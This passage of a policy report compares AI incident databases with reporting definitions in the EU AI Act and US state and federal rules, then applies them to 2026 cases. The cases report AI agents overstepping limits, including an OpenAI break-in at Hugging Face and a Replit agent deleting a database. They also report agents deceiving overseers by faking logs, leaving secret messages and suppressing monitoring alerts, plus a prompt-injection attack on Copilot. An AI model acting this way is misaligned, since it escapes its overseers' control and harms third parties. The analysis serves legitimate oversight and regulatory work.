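The tracker's web page lets users sort by an incident's highest rating in any category and by a separate rating of its impact on national security. An earlier version also scored direct and indirect harm separately and rated the quality of the information behind each classification. The quality rating is useful for excluding thinly reported events.

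The project tested the coding in a small pilot, described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two human reviewers and eight models coded the same ten incidents, and the human reviewers often disagreed with each other about severity. The pilot used the ten older categories of harm, so it didn't test how well models rate the three new ones.

The project planned to replace the model then in use, Anthropic's Sonnet 4, and to reclassify every incident with revised instructions. Severity ratings downloaded before and after that change may differ even without new information about the incidents, so a researcher should record the date of the data and, if possible, the model that coded it.

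### The OECD's monitor and its reporting framework

The OECD's definition of an incident also covers breaches of laws that protect labour and intellectual property, which the AIID's one-line definition does not mention. The OECD has a "serious" grade for both incidents and hazards, and its scale ends with "disaster".

The OECD applies these definitions in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). In 2025, Perset and colleagues listed its 27 criteria, which include the type of harm, the people affected, the industry, the country, a summary, and an explanation of why the event counts as an AI incident. AIM's severity field mostly concerned physical harm, with values such as hazard, injury and death, so it had no obvious value for a large financial loss.

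The common reporting framework was meant to improve on this. It has 29 fields in eight groups, and anyone could use it to report an event, including a company, an official or a victim.

| Group | Mandatory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | Title; description; how the AI relates to the event; who is submitting; supporting material | First known date; country; system name and version; developer or deployer |
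| Harm | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; unintended or wrongful use |
| People | None | Groups affected; impact on rights; OECD principles at stake |
| Economic setting | None | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Training data | None | Link to the data |
| Model | None | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction between several systems |
| Task | None | What the system does; maximum autonomy |
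| Other | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the event; further information |

A submitter can therefore complete a valid report without giving the date, the country, or the name of the system or its developer. This makes reporting easier for a victim who doesn't know those things. But two people could report the same event without giving enough detail for anyone to match their reports. A national authority that adopts the framework may make more fields mandatory.

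Ten of the 29 fields appeared in at least three of the four schemes the OECD compared, which included the AIID and AIM. The other 19 add details that Perset and colleagues thought important, such as the amount of harm.

For the relationship between the AI and the event, a submitter can select any of these values and add an explanation:

| Value | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | A malfunction or wrong output is the main reason | A self-driving car misreads a road sign and crashes |
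| Contributing factor | The AI plays a secondary part | Badly managed traffic signals add to congestion during an emergency |
| Failure to act | The AI misses something it should have caught | A fraud detector overlooks suspicious payments |
| Overreliance and intentional misuse | A person trusts the AI too much, or abuses it | A doctor accepts a wrong suggestion; somebody uses face recognition to spy on people |
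| Human error | A developer, operator or user makes a mistake | A data scientist trains a model on flawed data |
| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | The AI works as intended but breaks the law | A system violates privacy rules |

The fourth value gives a careless doctor and a deliberate spy the same code, and only the written explanation distinguishes them. The framework also lets a submitter select more than one severity value, so somebody could mark the same event as both a hazard and a serious incident. Allowing only one value, the highest applicable grade, would avoid this.

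Perset and colleagues planned to let the public submit reports to AIM in this format and to tag news stories with the same fields. AIM's older data should therefore be kept separate from any reports in the new format unless the OECD has recoded the older data.

### AIAAIC

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) covers controversies as well as incidents, and is not limited to AI. In 2023 Hoffmann and Frase described its coding as high-level. They noted that AIAAIC and the AIID both showed a steep rise in incidents but that their totals differed substantially, probably because the two databases define harm and collect cases differently.

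The project has since developed a classification of harms. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) argues that earlier taxonomies are often narrow or unclear and mostly serve practitioners and governments. Its contributors wanted the wider public to understand theirs, and they tested drafts by asking volunteers and other outsiders to code incidents. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) still found the AIID and AIAAIC too different in structure and level of detail for researchers to combine their data easily.

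### How the schemes describe an agent

Most of these schemes date from before AI agents were common. The AIID's editors now have a tag for "AI agent systems", which they use only if the evidence shows that a system carried out consequential tasks in several steps, using tools or powers it was given. A company's description of its product as an "agent" isn't enough. The table shows how a coder who had read only the newspaper article might describe Brightwater's agent.

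| Scheme | Field | Likely value |
|---|---|---|
| AIID record | Implicated systems | AI agent systems |
| CSET | Autonomy | 1, the highest |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Entity, intention and timing | AI; unintentional; post-deployment |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Subdomain | "Lack of capability or robustness", or "AI pursuing its own goals" |
| OECD framework | Maximum autonomy | High, with no human involved |

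CSET's autonomy levels run from 1 (most autonomous) to 3 (least), the reverse of the OECD's order. CSET's field records how the system operated at the time of the incident, whereas the OECD's records the most autonomy it could have. If Brightwater's agent could act alone but a pharmacist was supervising it that day, CSET's coders would choose level 2, while the OECD value would still be high.

The choice of MIT subdomain depends on facts that the newspaper doesn't have. The incident would fit the subdomain for lack of capability if the agent misread the prescription, or the one for AI that acts against its users' goals if the agent understood the rule about pharmacists and ignored it. The latter subdomain has no separate values for deception, seeking power or exploiting a badly designed objective, so a model that tricked its developer would get the same code as a pharmacy agent that skipped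 an approval.

CSET also has a field for whether one AI was interacting with another. Its codebook says this "happens very rarely" and gives the example of two chatbots in conversation. CSET stopped coding incidents in June 2024, so the field has no data on the groups of agents that companies have used since.

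## Which parts of the legal definitions have a matching field?

Few legal elements correspond exactly to a database field. The crosswalk below covers 26 elements from the EU AI Act, the three state laws and the US federal guidance. Four have a field with the same meaning, 14 overlap with a field, and eight have none. The grades work as follows:

- Same: the value of the field normally settles whether the legal element is true.
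- Overlapping: the field concerns the same matter, but a coder needs at least one further fact.
- Absent: no field or permitted value names the matter, so a coder could record it only in free text.

A field that matches a legal definition is of little use if nobody has filled it in. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes the AIID's core fields as present in nearly all records. But most of the matching fields below belong to optional classifications. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of these to the whole database.

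The crosswalk also includes a newer collection with fields that the older schemes lack. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes 487 records of events involving AI agents that became public between 2022 and September 2026. Of these, 285 are flaws that were responsibly disclosed or demonstrated in research, and only five of those led to real harm. Each record has fields for what the agent did, whether an attacker triggered it and whether it got past a safeguard.

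### The crosswalk

"States" means California, New York and Illinois, and "Registry" means the Agent Incident Registry.

| Legal element | Source | Nearest field | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes** | | | | |
| Death | EU, states | CSET number of deaths; OECD "death" | Same | Both record deaths |
| Bodily injury | States | CSET number of injuries | Same | The count includes slight injuries |
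| Serious harm to health; serious injury | EU; states | CSET number of injuries; OECD severity | Overlapping | The count ignores seriousness; the OECD grade covers the whole event |
| Serious harm to property; over $1 billion in damage or loss | EU; states | OECD "economic/property" and "economic losses" | Overlapping | The fields include losses that the laws exclude |
| Serious harm to the environment | EU | OECD "environmental" | Overlapping | No value for extent, duration or reversibility |
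| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | EU | CSET sectors affected; OECD critical functions | Overlapping | The fields name the sector, not the scale |
| The disruption is irreversible | EU | None | Absent | A short outage and a permanent loss get the same sector value |
| Infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | EU | CSET violation of rights; OECD adverse impact on rights | Overlapping | The fields record an effect on people, not a breach of a legal duty |
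| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident | States | CSET deaths plus injuries | Overlapping | Slight injuries count, and one entry can cover many events |
| **Events** | | | | |
| Unauthorised access to, or modification or exfiltration of, weights | States, EU Code | None | Absent | The Registry's "AI as target" covers any exposure of an AI system |
| Loss of control | States | None | Absent | Autonomy fields describe how freely a system operated |
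| Deception of the developer | States | None | Absent | Existing fields concern intended harm or deceived members of the public |
| Uninstructed action by an agent | US guidance | Registry causal role and disclosure class | Overlapping | They show whether an attacker was involved, but not what the operator had instructed |
| Compromise of the operator's controls | US guidance | Registry safeguard bypass | Overlapping | An attacker may have caused the bypass |
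| Listed conduct, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack | States | MIT subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Overlapping | One code covers several kinds of conduct |
| No meaningful human oversight of that conduct | States | CSET autonomy level 1 | Overlapping | Oversight can be meaningful without being simultaneous |
| **Context** | | | | |
| Evaluation designed to elicit deception | States | CSET fields on tests | Overlapping | They record a test but not its purpose |
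| Internal use | States | MIT timing; CSET "deployed or sold" | Overlapping | The values also cover training and testing |
| High-risk AI system | EU | MIT tracker's EU risk level | Overlapping | A language model estimates the level from press reports |
| Frontier model, or model with systemic risk | States; EU | None | Absent | The developer's name doesn't show the model's legal status |
| **Causation and risk** | | | | |
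| Harm follows "directly or indirectly" | EU | OECD relationship to the incident | Same | The values include direct and indirect links |
| Catastrophic risk | States | OECD "serious hazard" | Overlapping | The possible death of one person is enough |
| Risk has materially increased | States | None | Absent | No field holds an earlier level of risk |
| **Dates** | | | | |
| Occurrence | EU, states | Date fields of the AIID, CSET and OECD | Same | All record when the event happened or began |
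| Discovery or awareness | EU, states | None | Absent | The date fields describe the event, not what the company knew |
| Report to the authority | EU, states | None | Absent | Databases cite published sources, not confidential filings |

Only the Registry has a field for uninstructed action or for compromised controls. A researcher who used only the AIID, its classifications and the OECD and MIT schemes would therefore find ten elements without a field instead of eight.

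None of the events in the legal definitions has an exactly matching database field. For outcomes, most fields name or count a harm but don't record whether it was serious enough to meet the legal definition. Three of the four context elements have a partial match.

### Harm to people and property

CSET's injury count fits the state laws better than it fits the EU Act, because the count and the state clauses on weights and loss of control both include slight injuries. For Brightwater's customer, a value of 1 shows that a bodily injury occurred, but not whether the harm was serious, which the EU Act requires it to be.

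Mental illness causes a different mismatch. The Commission's draft guidance treats serious psychological disease as serious harm to health, and Perset and Aranda also place psychological harm under health. However, the CSET definitions on the AI Incident Database count injuries only when there is harm to physical health or safety. If a man spent a month in a psychiatric ward after a chatbot encouraged his delusions, CSET's injury count would be zero, although the EU element would probably be met. The OECD's "psychological" value would record the type of harm but not how ill he was.

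The definitions of property harm also differ. Perset and Aranda include financial harm and damage to an organisation's reputation, while the state laws exclude a fall in a company's share value. If Tessel's shares lost $2 billion after an accident, a coder could record that sum under the OECD's "economic losses", and a researcher who compared it with the states' $1 billion threshold would wrongly conclude that the loss met it. Even where a field is suitable, the figures may be missing. Kumar and colleagues have a field for bands of financial loss but left it out of their analysis because too few sources reported the information.

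### "More than 50 people" and "irreversible"

If the deaths and injuries CSET records for an event add up to 50 or fewer, and the reports are complete, the event did not cause casualties on the scale described in the states' definition of catastrophic risk. A higher total leaves the question open because some of the injuries may be minor.

A high total may also come from many separate events. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes a search of the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found 12 entries for 2025, which represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Six entries concerned individual people, three reported safety tests and three described a wider pattern. An entry about a wider pattern can easily exceed 50 cases without describing a "single incident", which the state laws require.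 CSET planned to cover the spread of harm in a future version of its framework, according to the CSET summary, but no current field does.

For critical infrastructure, a three-day blackout and the permanent destruction of a substation would both receive the value for energy. The OECD's severity field can show that a disruption was irreversible, but only when infrastructure is the sole harm. Perset and Aranda define a serious incident involving infrastructure as one with a "serious and irreversible disruption", so a submitter who selects "serious incident" in such a case has implicitly judged the disruption irreversible. If somebody also died, the death alone would justify the grade, so the grade would not show whether the disruption was irreversible.

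Another CSET field records whether an event affected people's access to critical or public services, such as health care, voting or transport. A booking error that kept one patient from using a clinic could qualify, so a positive value does not show that any infrastructure stopped working.

### Infringement of rights

The EU clause on fundamental rights requires a legal conclusion, whereas the database fields describe what happened to people. CSET's coder only has to decide whether a violation of human rights, civil rights, civil liberties or democratic norms occurred. That judgement does not depend on EU law, which may not apply in the country where the event happened.

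Discrimination is only a partial match because CSET and EU law use different lists of protected characteristics. CSET's list includes geography, ideology and financial means. If a recruitment tool in Spain marked down applicants from poor neighbourhoods, CSET's coder could record differential treatment by geography. EU law on equal treatment at work does not treat address itself as a protected characteristic, so a lawyer would have to show, for example, that the address stood in for ethnic origin.

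The reverse can happen with age. CSET's codebook notes that US federal law protects people over 40 from age discrimination, but EU employment law protects younger workers too. If the same tool rejected applicants for being under 30, a coder who relied on the codebook might record no discrimination, although the employer might have infringed an EU obligation.

These differences make existing counts hard to reuse. The CSET charts on the AI Incident Database show 43 incidents with differential treatment by race, 37 of which met CSET's definition of AI harm. CSET's coders were not applying EU law, so neither number can be used as a count of infringements.

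Privacy cases raise the same difficulty. If Brightwater's agent emailed medical records to the wrong patient, a coder could choose the MIT domain "privacy and security", and Brightwater might well have breached EU data protection law. But a company can also breach that law without a leak, for instance by processing records without a legal basis. No patient would notice, and a news-based database would probably have no entry to code.

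In the OECD framework, the closest value is "failure to comply with legal frameworks", but Perset and colleagues reserve it for systems that work as intended. A system that discriminates because of a malfunction would have "direct cause" as its main value. The compliance value also covers breaches of any law, including laws unrelated to fundamental rights. Perset and Aranda's broader category of rights violations includes hate speech, misinformation and damage to a person's reputation, so treating it as equivalent to the EU clause would probably count too many events.

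### Loss of control and levels of autonomy

Autonomy fields describe how independently a system operates. This can vary separately from loss of control, which concerns the difference between the control people were supposed to have and the control they actually had.

Suppose Brightwater had authorised its agent to change doses without approval. A harmful change would then have been a bad decision by an autonomous system, with no obvious loss of control. In the original example, the agent was supposed to wait for a pharmacist and did not. In both cases, CSET's coders would choose level 1, the highest level of autonomy, because nobody was supervising the agent at the time.

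Comparing the OECD's field for maximum autonomy with CSET's field for autonomy at the time of the incident could help show whether a system exceeded its intended freedom. If the OECD coder recorded that a human had to approve each action and the CSET coder recorded that the system acted alone, the mismatch would suggest that it had. This comparison doesn't work if the OECD coder inferred the maximum from the incident itself, and few incidents are likely to have both values.

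It would also be wrong to use high autonomy as a proxy for loss of control in statistics. In the Registry's records of generative systems that acted, Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 54 per cent of cases with fully autonomous systems and 8 per cent of cases where a person had to approve actions. They caution that the difference does not show an effect of autonomy. The approval group contained only two records of attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, compared with 33 in the fully autonomous group, and such records usually involve real harm whatever the level of autonomy.

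Autonomy fields are more useful for another part of the state laws, where catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks and certain crimes that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". CSET's level 1, no simultaneous human oversight, very closely matches this wording, and the remaining difference is timing. If a gang leaves an agent to attack a bank overnight and reviews its plan each morning, level 1 may apply overnight, but a court could still consider the morning review meaningful oversight.

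### Deception of the developer

The state laws' deception clause covers a model deceiving its own developer. Database fields on intent and deception mostly cover other cases. One CSET field records human intent, specifically whether somebody designed or deployed the AI to do harm. Its field for detrimental content covers deepfakes, misrepresented identities and scam emails, which usually deceive members of the public.

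The MIT causal taxonomy comes closer because it can record an AI as the entity that acted intentionally. Take the Tessel model that opened a forbidden file and edited the log. A coder might enter:

| Field | Likely value |
|---|---|
| MIT entity | AI |
| MIT intention | Intentional |
| MIT timing | Pre-deployment, if Tessel had not released the model |
| MIT subdomain | AI pursuing its own goals |
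| CSET tangible harm | None, or a possible harm that was not imminent |
| CSET detrimental content | No |

Suppose instead that the model had openly refused to close the file and left the log untouched. Tessel's staff would have seen everything, so the model would not have deceived them, yet the coder could enter the same six values. Deception of the developer is the clearest case of a missing field, because even a combination of existing fields cannot identify it.

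To choose the MIT value for intention, a coder must also judge whether the model was pursuing a goal. A coder who thought the log edit was a programming error would choose "unintentional", and the record would look like one for an ordinary software fault.

### Stolen weights and uninstructed actions

No scheme has a value for stolen weights. The Registry has 69 records with the causal role "AI as target", in which the AI system was the object of an exposure rather than the actor. The theft of a model's weights would fit this role, but so would a leak of customer data from an AI service. The weights clauses in the laws apply only to the model's own parameters.

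Uninstructed action has a better match. In the Registry, the value "agent acted" shows that the system took the action, and the class "safety failure" means that no adversary supplied the trigger. Kumar and colleagues list 92 safety failures, and somebody suffered a real consequence in 87 of them. One example is a coding agent on the software platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to make changes.

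The value "agent acted" is not enough by itself to identify a control incident. In June 2025, researchers demonstrated that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data. The Registry counts a request as agent action if the system makes it without an intervening human choice, even when an attacker's text prompted it. Under the federal guidance, this would not be a control incident because the attacker directed the action.

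Two further gaps remain:

- An agent may faithfully carry out a badly written instruction. If Brightwater had mistakenly told its agent to double every dose below a certain level, the event could be a safety failure without an attacker, but the action would still be instructed.
- The Registry's class field also records how an event came to light. If researchers observed an uninstructed escape during a study, a coder might choose "research demonstration" instead of "safety failure", and the record would no longer show that no attacker was involved.

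Most of these cases could be settled by knowing what the agent was allowed to do, but that information is usually inside the company. National Law Review notes that the federal guidance advises operators to define each agent's intended security boundary and scope of action. Coders could compare the agent's action with that definition if they had it, but from news reports they can only guess what its instructions allowed.

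The Registry's safeguards field has a similar problem. It records whether something bypassed a safeguard, which is relevant to both control incidents and loss of control, but an attacker may have caused the bypass. Kumar and colleagues excluded these outcomes from their statistics because the sources gave too little information about them.

### Tests, internal use and covered models

CSET records context in four fields on tests. They separate controlled conditions, such as an isolated computer system, a regulatory sandbox or a test track for self-driving cars, from operational conditions, which are closer to real use.

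The state laws, however, exclude deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". A test of a model's honesty and a test of its programming skills would have the same CSET value, although only the first would clearly fall under the exclusion. The fields also have no value for an event that starts in controlled conditions and ends in the real world, such as a Tessel agent breaking out of an isolated test and entering a supplier's server.

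The codebook also appears to contain a copying error in its field for developer tests in operational conditions. Under its instructions, coders answer yes if the conditions were controlled and also answer no if they were controlled. The charts page has a sensible explanation of the field, which CSET's coders may have followed, but the data need checking before anyone uses them to apply an exclusion.

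The definitions of deployment agree more closely on internal use than the fields do. California's SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, except primarily for development or evaluation. Under MIT's timing field, a model is likewise undeployed while only its developers use it.

"Pre-deployment" does not establish internal use, because it also covers accidents during training and testing. It can also miss internal use. If Tessel's accountants used a model that Tessel also sold to the public, an accident in the accounts department would involve internal use of a deployed model. The OECD's value "research and development" for the business function is only a weak hint of internal use. The AIID's separate fields for developer and deployer do not distinguish internal from public use, because both would name Tessel whether the user was an employee or a member of the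 public using Tessel's own chatbot.

The model's legal status is harder to find. No field records how much computation was used in training or whether the EU treats the model as posing systemic risk. The developer's name is not enough to determine this status, because one company can make models above and below the threshold.

The EU's high-risk category partly matches the risk level that the MIT tracker assigns. A language model infers that level from press reports, but a system's legal category depends on its intended purpose and on whether other product laws apply, which journalists may not mention. Even a correct risk level would not show whether the provider had to file a report, because of the exemptions and the postponed rules.

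### Causation and increased risk

The OECD's relationship field is the best match for the EU's phrase "directly or indirectly". Perset and colleagues class a direct cause, a contributing factor and a failure to act as direct links, and the field's other named values as indirect links. One of the indirect values, overreliance, covers a physician who trusts a misread scan, and the Commission's draft treats a similar case as indirect causation.

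"Same" here refers to the wording of the Act. The draft guidance is narrower because it would exclude harm from unexpected operator errors, while the OECD's "human error" value includes all operator errors. CSET's causal field is also narrower than the Act because the technology must be "directly and clearly linked" to the outcome. A coder could reasonably answer "maybe" for an indirect harm that the Act would include, so "maybe" and "no" should not count as evidence that the EU element is false.

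The deception clause in the state laws requires a demonstration of "materially increased catastrophic risk". The OECD's "serious hazard" covers an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster, including the death of one person. It differs from catastrophic risk in scale, and it records a level of risk rather than an increase. A coder might choose "serious hazard" after Tessel's model edited its log, but might have chosen the same value the day before. To judge an increase, the coder would need two assessments or a stated baseline, and no scheme includes either.

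One CSET field partly matches a related duty, the states' 24-hour notice requirement for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The field's value for imminent tangible harm overlaps with that risk, but it also includes imminent damage to property and applies to incidents that the states do not define as critical.

### Dates

Every scheme has a field for when an event happened, although the OECD's is optional. CSET has separate fields for the year, month and day, and coders note whether the date is an estimate. If there were several occurrences, they enter the earliest date. This corresponds to the start date that the EU forms require, but CSET has no field for an end date.

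None of the schemes records when the company discovered the event or notified an authority, and these delays can be long. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, gives three examples from 2026. Anthropic said its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police had gone undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach in May.

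These events were not necessarily reportable, but they show why a researcher cannot use the date of occurrence to check a deadline. If an event happened on 1 June and a company filed its report on 15 August, the report might be more than two months late or on time, depending on when the company learned of the event. An outside researcher would need the date the company learned of the event and the date it filed its report, and both are missing.

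### Database categories without a legal counterpart

Databases also collect many events that none of the laws would normally make reportable and the federal guidance would not normally cover. Some database categories describe a type of content or a technical cause, and others describe harms that build up over time rather than result from a single event.

| Database category | Scheme | Why it normally falls outside |
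|---|---|---|
| Controversies, and automation without AI | AIAAIC | There may be no harmful event or no AI system |
| Issues and vulnerabilities | AIID, AVID | A known flaw has not yet caused an event |
| False, offensive or misleading content | MIT, CSET | The content is not itself a listed outcome |
| Fraud and scams with ordinary AI tools | MIT | The tool usually works as designed, and losses are far below $1 billion |
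| Damage to an organisation's reputation | OECD | It is not damage to property in the relevant legal sense |
| Harm to people's ability to know what is true | MIT tracker | No definition has a clause for it |
| Gradual economic and social change | MIT | Nobody can identify one event to report |
| Technical causes, such as poor generalisation | GMF | The definitions do not depend on the technical cause |

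*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) reports that AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, sorts risks into security, ethics and performance. It also reports that AIAAIC has collected more than 2,200 incidents and classifies harm into nine main categories with 69 subcategories. AIAAIC's classification is far more detailed than any of the legal definitions requires, but the extra detail would not show whether a company lost control of a model or somebody stole its weights.

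In the MIT coding, the unmatched categories of fraud, disinformation, surveillance and misinformation account for 386 of 988 incidents, or 39 per cent. Some of these incidents could still be reportable. If a chatbot's false medical advice killed a patient, the death could make the event a serious incident under the EU definition, whatever its subject category. A coder should therefore check the outcome of an entry before discarding it because of its category.

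Intellectual property is a borderline case. The OECD's definition covers it, but the state definitions have no equivalent. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property, so a lawyer could argue that a serious copyright breach falls under the Act's clause on fundamental rights. But the Commission's requirement of large-scale interference would exclude most individual disputes.

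*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* criticises the EU definition for excluding many harms that are serious by common-sense standards. It also warns that news-based databases under-represent chronic and diffuse harms, so some harms that fall outside the legal definitions will be scarce in the databases too.

The Registry has a different gap, because Kumar and colleagues exclude deepfakes, audits of biased output, disputes over training data, and non-generative systems that decide eligibility or rank people. These exclusions leave out many recruitment and lending tools, which are typical subjects of the EU's rights clause. A researcher who wanted both the Registry's fields for agent behaviour and many rights cases would have to combine the Registry with another database and check for duplicates, because the Registry counts a whole campaign as one record and the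 AIID may not.

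## How do real incidents come out under the laws and in the databases?

None of the five cases below clearly meets California's definition of a critical safety incident. Three involve control incidents under the federal guidance. EU rules probably cover the break-in at Hugging Face and an espionage campaign, and they might cover a death attributed to a chatbot.

Some of these events happened before the relevant rules existed, so the question is whether each event would meet the definition as it stands in December 2026, not whether a company broke the law. For the EU, the analysis applies the duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk, read with the Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. It assumes that every model involved falls into that category. The author coded all the database values from the published codebooks rather than copying them from existing entries,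 and the databases' own coders might choose differently.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when about 700 of its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing.

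In the EU, the breach is probably reportable, because the Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that involves their model. It fits the four outcomes in the Act itself less well, because nobody died and published accounts describe unauthorised access rather than infrastructure or property that stopped working. If the agents copied personal data, there may also have been a breach of EU data protection law, but a lawyer would need to know what they took.

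OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI. This doesn't show that it had to, since a cautious company might report an event it considers outside the definition.

The start of the five days is also unclear. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, Mission Local reports, but it limited the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The activity in May could not have started the five days for a break-in that had not yet happened, but it might have been a sign of separate incidents with their own deadlines.

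**California.** Cal OES decided that SB 53 did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

This seems right for three of the four clauses:

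- The loss-of-control clause requires a death or bodily injury, and there was none.
- The weights clause has the same requirement. The attorney general alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, but even if that access extended to model weights, nobody was hurt.
- The catastrophic risk clause lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the relevant conduct, but nobody has reported losses anywhere near $1 billion.

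Whether the deception clause applies is less clear, because it does not require harm. According to Mission Local's account of METR's findings, the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. If they did this to evade OpenAI's monitoring, the clause's first three conditions are probably met. The fourth probably is too, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The outcome would then depend on whether the faked logs demonstrate a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. Cal OES could reasonably conclude that they don't. Mission Local does not report whether officials considered the clause.

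Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach because it had several triggers. At least two seem to fit, autonomous action by a model and a critical failure of technical controls. But SB 1047 also required a demonstrable increase in the risk of a critical harm, which OpenAI could have disputed.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was well known that no frontier company had met the act's thresholds for an incident report when legislators passed it. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's act, called Newsom's veto of SB 1047 a mistake. In September, he joined Wiener and Illinois representative Daniel Didech in calling for an industry-wide safety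 pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

Newsom's spokesperson defended SB 53, telling Mission Local that its design allowed for updates as threats changed. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna argued for federal regulation instead. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which also notes that similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

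**The attorney general's suit.** California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The suit does not appear to rely on SB 53. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* both list two legal bases, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its Civil Code provisions on public nuisance.

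One likely reason is that OpenAI had a duty to report the breach only if it was a critical safety incident, and Cal OES had already said it was not. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is closer to Bonta's allegation that OpenAI misled the public about safety. But he would have had to show that the statements concerned a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. Unfair competition law has no such threshold, but the state is asking for penalties of only $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million.

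The complaint still contains evidence relevant to SB 53. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had "lost control" of agents more than 80 times in tests. This supports treating the first half of the loss-of-control clause as met in the Hugging Face incident, although OpenAI may not have meant the phrase in its legal sense. IBTimes UK cautions that these 80 cases are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

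Another allegation is closer to the deception clause than the breach is. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The exclusion for evaluations would not apply to ordinary internal use. Somebody would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

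OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, reports that the company denies stonewalling the investigation and says it has found no other incident as severe. She also quotes Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, who thinks the pretrial exchange of evidence could produce a fuller account of what happened. That could give coders facts that no news report contains, unless the parties settle first.

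Under the federal definition, the breach would be a control incident because the models took the decisive actions without instruction. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. For Hugging Face, the same event was an ordinary cybersecurity incident because its servers were the target.

The AIID would probably have one entry, with OpenAI as both developer and deployer and Hugging Face as the harmed party. Under the MIT taxonomies, I would code the entity as AI, the outcome as intentional and the subdomain as an AI pursuing its own goals. The timing is unclear because OpenAI was testing two models and, according to CBS News, had not released one of them. CSET's autonomy value would be 1, the highest. Its field for interaction between AIs would also apply because the agents exchanged messages.

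Even the incident's date depends on which event counts as its start. The AIID would normally use the day the attack on Hugging Face began. An EU report might give a start date in June if the company treated the agents' first unauthorised access to the internet as the start.

### OpenAI's model posts on GitHub

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a model built for long tasks had posted publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, against its instructions. OpenAI was using the model internally at the time.

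This was probably a control incident. The model's instructions set the limits of its task, and the federal guidance lists unauthorised messages to outsiders among its examples. The uncertain part of the definition is whether the action was "significant". A post that revealed confidential code would clearly be significant, but a harmless comment might not be.

Based on these facts, neither the EU nor California would require a report. The post did not cause any of the Act's four outcomes, and there was no serious cybersecurity breach unless the post exposed something sensitive. In California, someone could argue that OpenAI briefly lost control of the model, but the loss-of-control clause requires an injury, and there was none. The deception clause could apply only if the model had also tried to hide the post from OpenAI. California treats internal use as a detail to include in a report, not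 as a reason to file one.

The AIID's editors might not accept the event. It happened and reached the outside world, but it is hard to identify anyone who was harmed or nearly harmed. A different post could have qualified. GovAI mentions an agent that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, and the project's users would have counted as nearly harmed.

If the editors accepted the GitHub post, the author would give it the same three values as Hugging Face: AI, intentional, and an AI pursuing its own goals. The timing would be pre-deployment if OpenAI had not released the model.

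### Anthropic's visa forms and police tip

Two of the several events in Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure are useful here. In one, a model under test filed the 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website. In the other, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, which TechRadar dates to 18 July. The link Hoefer gives for the episode describes it as a homicide tip.

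Under EU law, the result depends on an event's outcome, and neither event had an outcome that qualifies. The State Department said nobody had compromised its systems, so there was no cybersecurity breach, and no account of the tip mentions an injury or an arrest.

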